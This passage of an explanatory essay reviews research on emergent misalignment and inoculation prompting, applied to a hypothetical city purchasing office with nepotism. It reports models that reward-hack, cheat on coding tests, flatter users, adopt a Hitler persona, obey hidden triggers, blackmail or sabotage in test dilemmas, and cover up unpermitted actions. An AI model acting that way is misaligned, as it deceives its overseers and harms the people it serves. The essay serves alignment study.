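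Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure answers to the same requests, and the other learned from the same insecure answers, but with users asking for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Because the second control learned from the same insecure answers, the difference must come from what the requests imply about the assistant's motives. An assistant that slips a flaw into a user's program seems to mean harm, but it is being helpful if a teacher asked for the flaw.

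The effect varies between models and datasets. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on risky medical, financial and sports advice. The model then gave misaligned responses an average of 41 percent of the time across six tests on other subjects, such as deception and its own goals.

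Dubiński and colleagues later found that the control with a legitimate reason could also produce misaligned answers. When they added wording like that of the training requests to the eight questions, including a note that the answer was for legitimate purposes only, GPT-4.1 trained on the control data gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, compared with almost never on the plain questions. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

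### From insecure code to bribes

None of the experiments described here used records of bribery or self-dealing. The researchers chose or wrote the bad examples on purpose, so the errors were systematic, but nobody gained from them. Any conclusion about a corrupt court or purchasing office is therefore an inference.

Bribes may not have the same effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that emergent misalignment occurs because the model "perceives" malign intent in the training data. A capable model can find the flaw in insecure code, but Alder Construction's permit files don't mention its bribes.

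Training examples don't have to be immoral to cause emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues also produced it by training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Files from a purchasing office that kept choosing strange, overpriced bids might be odd enough to have some effect on a model, even if they never mentioned a bribe.

Real records also contain many honest decisions, which can hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the eight questions both in the standard way and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data.

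| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained in the Python format even when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations reduced GPT-4o's misalignment in that format to 0.41 percent, about ten times the rate on the standard test.

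Another of their experiments is closer to the situation where misconduct depends on a recorded feature of the case. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when they asked what to do about being bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. By analogy, a model trained on an office's files could pass general safety tests and still misbehave on cases that resemble the corrupt ones.

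### Asking for the misconduct during training

Suppose a city fine-tunes a model on its purchasing files, so that it learns to compare bids, check documents and write up awards. In one file, two firms offer to supply office chairs for about $18,000 and a third, Marlow Interiors, asks for $26,000. The file notes that Marlow belongs to the purchasing officer's brother-in-law. The officer chose Marlow. A developer using inoculation prompting would handle this example as follows:

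1. Write an instruction that asks for the misconduct, such as "You steer contracts to firms owned by your relatives."
2. Put the instruction in front of the file, leaving the file and the officer's decision as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model to predict the decision from the instruction and the file together.
4. Leave the instruction out when the city uses the model.

The developer hopes that the model will learn the useful skills generally but favour relatives only when told to.

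The training arithmetic shows why this might work. If the model gives the recorded decision a probability p, training pushes that decision's score up with a force proportional to 1 − p. Without the instruction, the model might give Marlow a 5 percent chance, so the force is 0.95. The instruction makes favouring Marlow the expected decision, so the model might give Marlow an 80 percent chance, which reduces the force to 0.20, about a fifth as strong. An instruction that raised Marlow's chance only to 10 percent would barely help, because the force would still be 0.90.

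Tan and colleagues explain inoculation in much the same way. The instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training does less to change the model's behaviour in general. This also explains why the users' legitimate reasons prevented broader misbehaviour in the second control of the insecure-code experiment.

The developer supplies the judgment that choosing Marlow was wrong, which the officer's decisions can't provide. This is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann argue a learner needs. But when the instruction is absent, the model's choice of bid depends on the honest files and on its earlier training. With records from a court like Luzerne's, where one judge decided every case, inoculation might stop the model from learning his habits, but the model's recommendations would then come from whatever it had already learned about juvenile detention.

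The instruction also has to match something in the file. If the officer had kept his brother-in-law's ownership of Marlow secret, an instruction about relatives would do little to make the model predict Marlow.

### The two papers of October 2025

Two teams discovered that they were both testing inoculation prompting, and published in the same month. Tan and colleagues began with a harmless case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. The trained model almost never used Spanish on new questions. It still often wrote in capitals, though less than it would have without inoculation. A smaller Qwen model didn't show this reduction.

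They then tried to prevent emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and unpopular tastes. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three. However, the models kept the narrow behaviour they were trained on, so those trained on insecure code still wrote it. A city that inoculated its model only against malice might therefore find that it still favours relatives, even if it no longer shows broad misalignment such as praising Nazis.

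Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, aimed at the narrow habits themselves and also measured the wanted skills.

| Wanted skill | Unwanted habit | Model | Habit with inoculation | Skill with inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | Hard-coding the answer to a visible test | Qwen 2 7B | Less frequent | More correct solutions |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving higher scores to any review that mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B | Much weaker | Best instruction restored most of the lost accuracy |
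| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with users' wrong answers | Gemma 2B | Less frequent with most instructions | Slightly worse |
| Writing persuasive replies | Harassment | Qwen 2 7B | Lower with four of five instructions | Slightly more persuasive |

Surprisingly, although every Python training example cheated, the model trained with two of the four instructions solved more problems correctly than it had before training, probably because it had learned to follow instructions and write valid code. In the harassment comparison, the baseline model was trained without inoculation but reminded to be respectful when tested.

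The restaurant reviews are the closest of these tests to the Alder case. Wichers and colleagues chose training reviews in which those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others scored 0 to 2, then reversed the pattern in the test. The scores were genuine, but the selection taught the model to favour a recorded feature. An instruction that named ambiance helped a lot, while one that named food or shoe size did much worse. A developer would probably have to know that Alder was the favoured firm to remove the favouritism this way.

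### Choosing the instruction

Wichers and colleagues propose choosing among candidate instructions by trying each one on the model before fine-tuning and picking the one that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. They tested this by correlating how strongly each instruction produced the behaviour before training with how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for harassment, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and the Mixtral version of the coding task. The method failed with the Qwen 2 coding model, which didn't follow any of the instructions before training.

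Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly change its effect. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. In the insecure-code tests, Tan and colleagues found that instructions mentioning malice worked better than those mentioning only evil.

A developer may be able to inoculate a model without knowing which examples are bad. Tan and colleagues made a dataset of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples, with a secret marker in the requests for the insecure ones. Without inoculation, the trained model was misaligned when the marker was present. They prevented most of this misalignment by telling the model during training that it was evil "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt", without identifying the marker or the poisoned examples. An instruction like "You favour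 bidders when something unusual is in the file" might similarly protect against an unknown briber, but only if the file contains a feature that the model can connect with the bribes.

### How the instruction changes training

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured what inoculation does inside a Qwen model as it learns an "evil" persona. The inoculation instructions made the evil answers easier to predict, as in the Marlow calculation, and brought the training signal along the model's internal "evil" direction close to zero. Forcing that signal one way or the other changed how much of the persona the model learned, but removing it left inoculation's protection intact, so the change in the signal explains only part of the effect.

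The model scored 91.9 out of 100 for evil after ordinary training and 31.5 when the researchers rotated three inoculating instructions. A single fixed instruction protected better but also suppressed more of a harmless habit in the same data. Single instructions reduced the sycophancy score from 94.1 to an average of 5.6.

The researchers found some sign that the model was learning to behave differently whenever the training instruction was missing. But that wasn't all it was learning, because neutral or random instructions left about 95 percent of the evil persona in place.

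Inoculation has to happen before the model learns the behavior. When Grant and colleagues inoculated a model that was already strongly evil and trained it on more evil data, its score was only 0.7 points lower than with ordinary training. Inoculation with single instructions worked somewhat better on a milder persona. A second method, which adds the "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, lowered the strongly evil model's score by 61 points. A developer who discovers corruption only after training would probably need to use something like this second method or start over.

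### Other prompts can bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model can still misbehave, even when nobody asks it to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The models then gave misaligned answers under several harmless instructions, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

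In the most striking case, the researchers trained a model on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. When asked its name in the same format as the training questions, the model said Hitler 31 percent of the time. Inoculating with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1 percent or less in seven of ten models. Putting the instruction back in the test prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. Results varied widely between training runs and between instructions.

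This could be a problem for the city. A sensible instruction for its purchasing model would be "Never steer contracts to firms owned by your relatives", which is worded much like the inoculating instruction but means the opposite. Nobody in these studies tested that sentence, so the developer should check whether it makes the favouritism return.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that most strongly revive a suppressed behaviour also produce internal activity closer to that produced by the inoculating instruction. Developers might use this similarity as a warning sign when deciding which prompts to test first.

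The risk is smaller when a model trains on its own answers instead of another model's, but decision records are always someone else's answers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give false answers to trivia questions. When they tested it with the exact inoculating instruction, it gave misaligned answers to the eight open questions 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6 percent after training on another model's.

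Inoculation also gives uneven protection in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained without inoculation cheated on coding tasks in about half of cases when tested with the training prompt. Models trained with it still cheated in 23 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the test prompt. Inoculation worked much better in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time during training but almost never once the researchers removed the inoculation instruction. Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026).

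The most basic limit for misconduct is that someone has to know about it. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that the developer must understand the unwanted behaviour before training and be able to describe it. Their method for choosing instructions also requires a way to measure the behaviour. In Luzerne, a developer in 2007 could have described the judge's harshness but not the payments.

### Adding clean examples

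If every example carries the inoculating instruction, the model is never trained to behave well without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore picked out a small set of examples known to be clean. They put varied, innocent prompts before these examples and the inoculating instruction before the rest. The known clean examples were 5 percent of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

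They tried this on six combinations of model and trait, with traits including sycophancy and giving dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. It reduced unwanted behaviour more than ordinary inoculation did when prompts didn't ask for that behaviour, and on average it preserved more of the wanted behaviour. Models trained on each of the three kinds of harmful advice also showed less emergent misalignment than with ordinary inoculation.

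Treating bad examples as clean substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, whereas adding the inoculating instruction to the start of clean examples did little harm, even when half of the inoculated examples were clean. A misconduct detector that raises many false alarms could therefore still be useful, as long as it misses few corrupt decisions. The developer could inoculate all the flagged decisions instead of deleting them.

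That could still go wrong if the detector flags honest approvals of first-time applicants, as in the earlier example. If the clean set includes too few of these approvals, the model may learn to approve first-time applicants only when someone tells it to do favours.

### Words that users cannot type

Anyone who guesses an inoculating instruction can type it and bring the behaviour back. To prevent this, Africa and Holmes add an invented word to the model's vocabulary. They teach the model its meaning with about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They then fine-tune on the bad examples with the invented word as the whole instruction, and on clean examples with other prompts. They delete the word before releasing the model, so users cannot enter it.

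A Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice with an English instruction and clean examples gave misaligned answers 32 percent of the time when a user typed the instruction. With the invented word, the rate was 0.1 percent. The method also worked on reward hacking but failed on sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes trained a Qwen model to agree with users' sums. It accepted 29.8 percent of wrong answers without inoculation, 27.4 percent with the invented word, and 17.7 percent with an English instruction and clean examples.

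The behaviour is still present but hidden. An attacker with the sports models' weights could find prompts that revived much of it in two of the three models tested. A city that kept its purchasing model on its own servers would be less vulnerable to this attack.

O'Brien and colleagues also used an invented word, but defined it earlier, before the model learned to hold conversations. Their training documents described AI systems that give harmful answers in a "quarantine" mode and behave well outside it. When the 120-billion-parameter model was then trained on risky advice in that mode, its rate of misalignment on other subjects fell from 41 to 17 percent. The result didn't carry over reliably to smaller and larger models in the same family, and prompts similar to the training prompts weakened the protection. Plain inoculation prompting did at least as well with less effort. *Shallow Beliefs*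 (2026) likewise reports that training on synthetic documents did not inoculate models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

### Teaching principles and reasons

All the methods so far keep the bad decisions in the training data. A developer could instead teach the model the principles that good decisions follow, and the reasons for them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared this with training on decisions alone. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

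| Additional training data | Misaligned behaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas, with the right action | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| About three times as much of the same, with reasoning | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the principles | 19% |

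The result in the second row is discouraging for learning from decision records, even honest ones. Every example showed the right choice in a situation much like those in the test, yet the model improved only a little. A permit file that says only "approved" likewise records a choice without the reasons for it. The advice data improved the model far more with about a tenth as much text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model only advised. It also produced the best results on a broader audit.

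In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models can learn different values from identical fine-tuning if they are first trained on documents about different principles. Teaching a model why conflicts of interest are wrong may therefore change what it later learns from a purchasing file, though these experiments didn't involve such files.

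Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. A city would be rewarding cheating if it taught its model the purchasing rules and then rewarded the model for matching the officer's awards.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, gave a more cautious assessment in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The May results are consistent with this warning, since the models trained only on right actions are a clear example of poor generalisation. A good score on three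 kinds of dilemma is therefore weak evidence about how a model would handle a bribe.

Training on principles also requires someone honest to write the reasons. Officials often have to justify their decisions in the file, but a developer who uses those justifications may train the model on false reasons. The officer who chose Marlow, for example, probably cited the quality of its chairs rather than the real reason for the choice.
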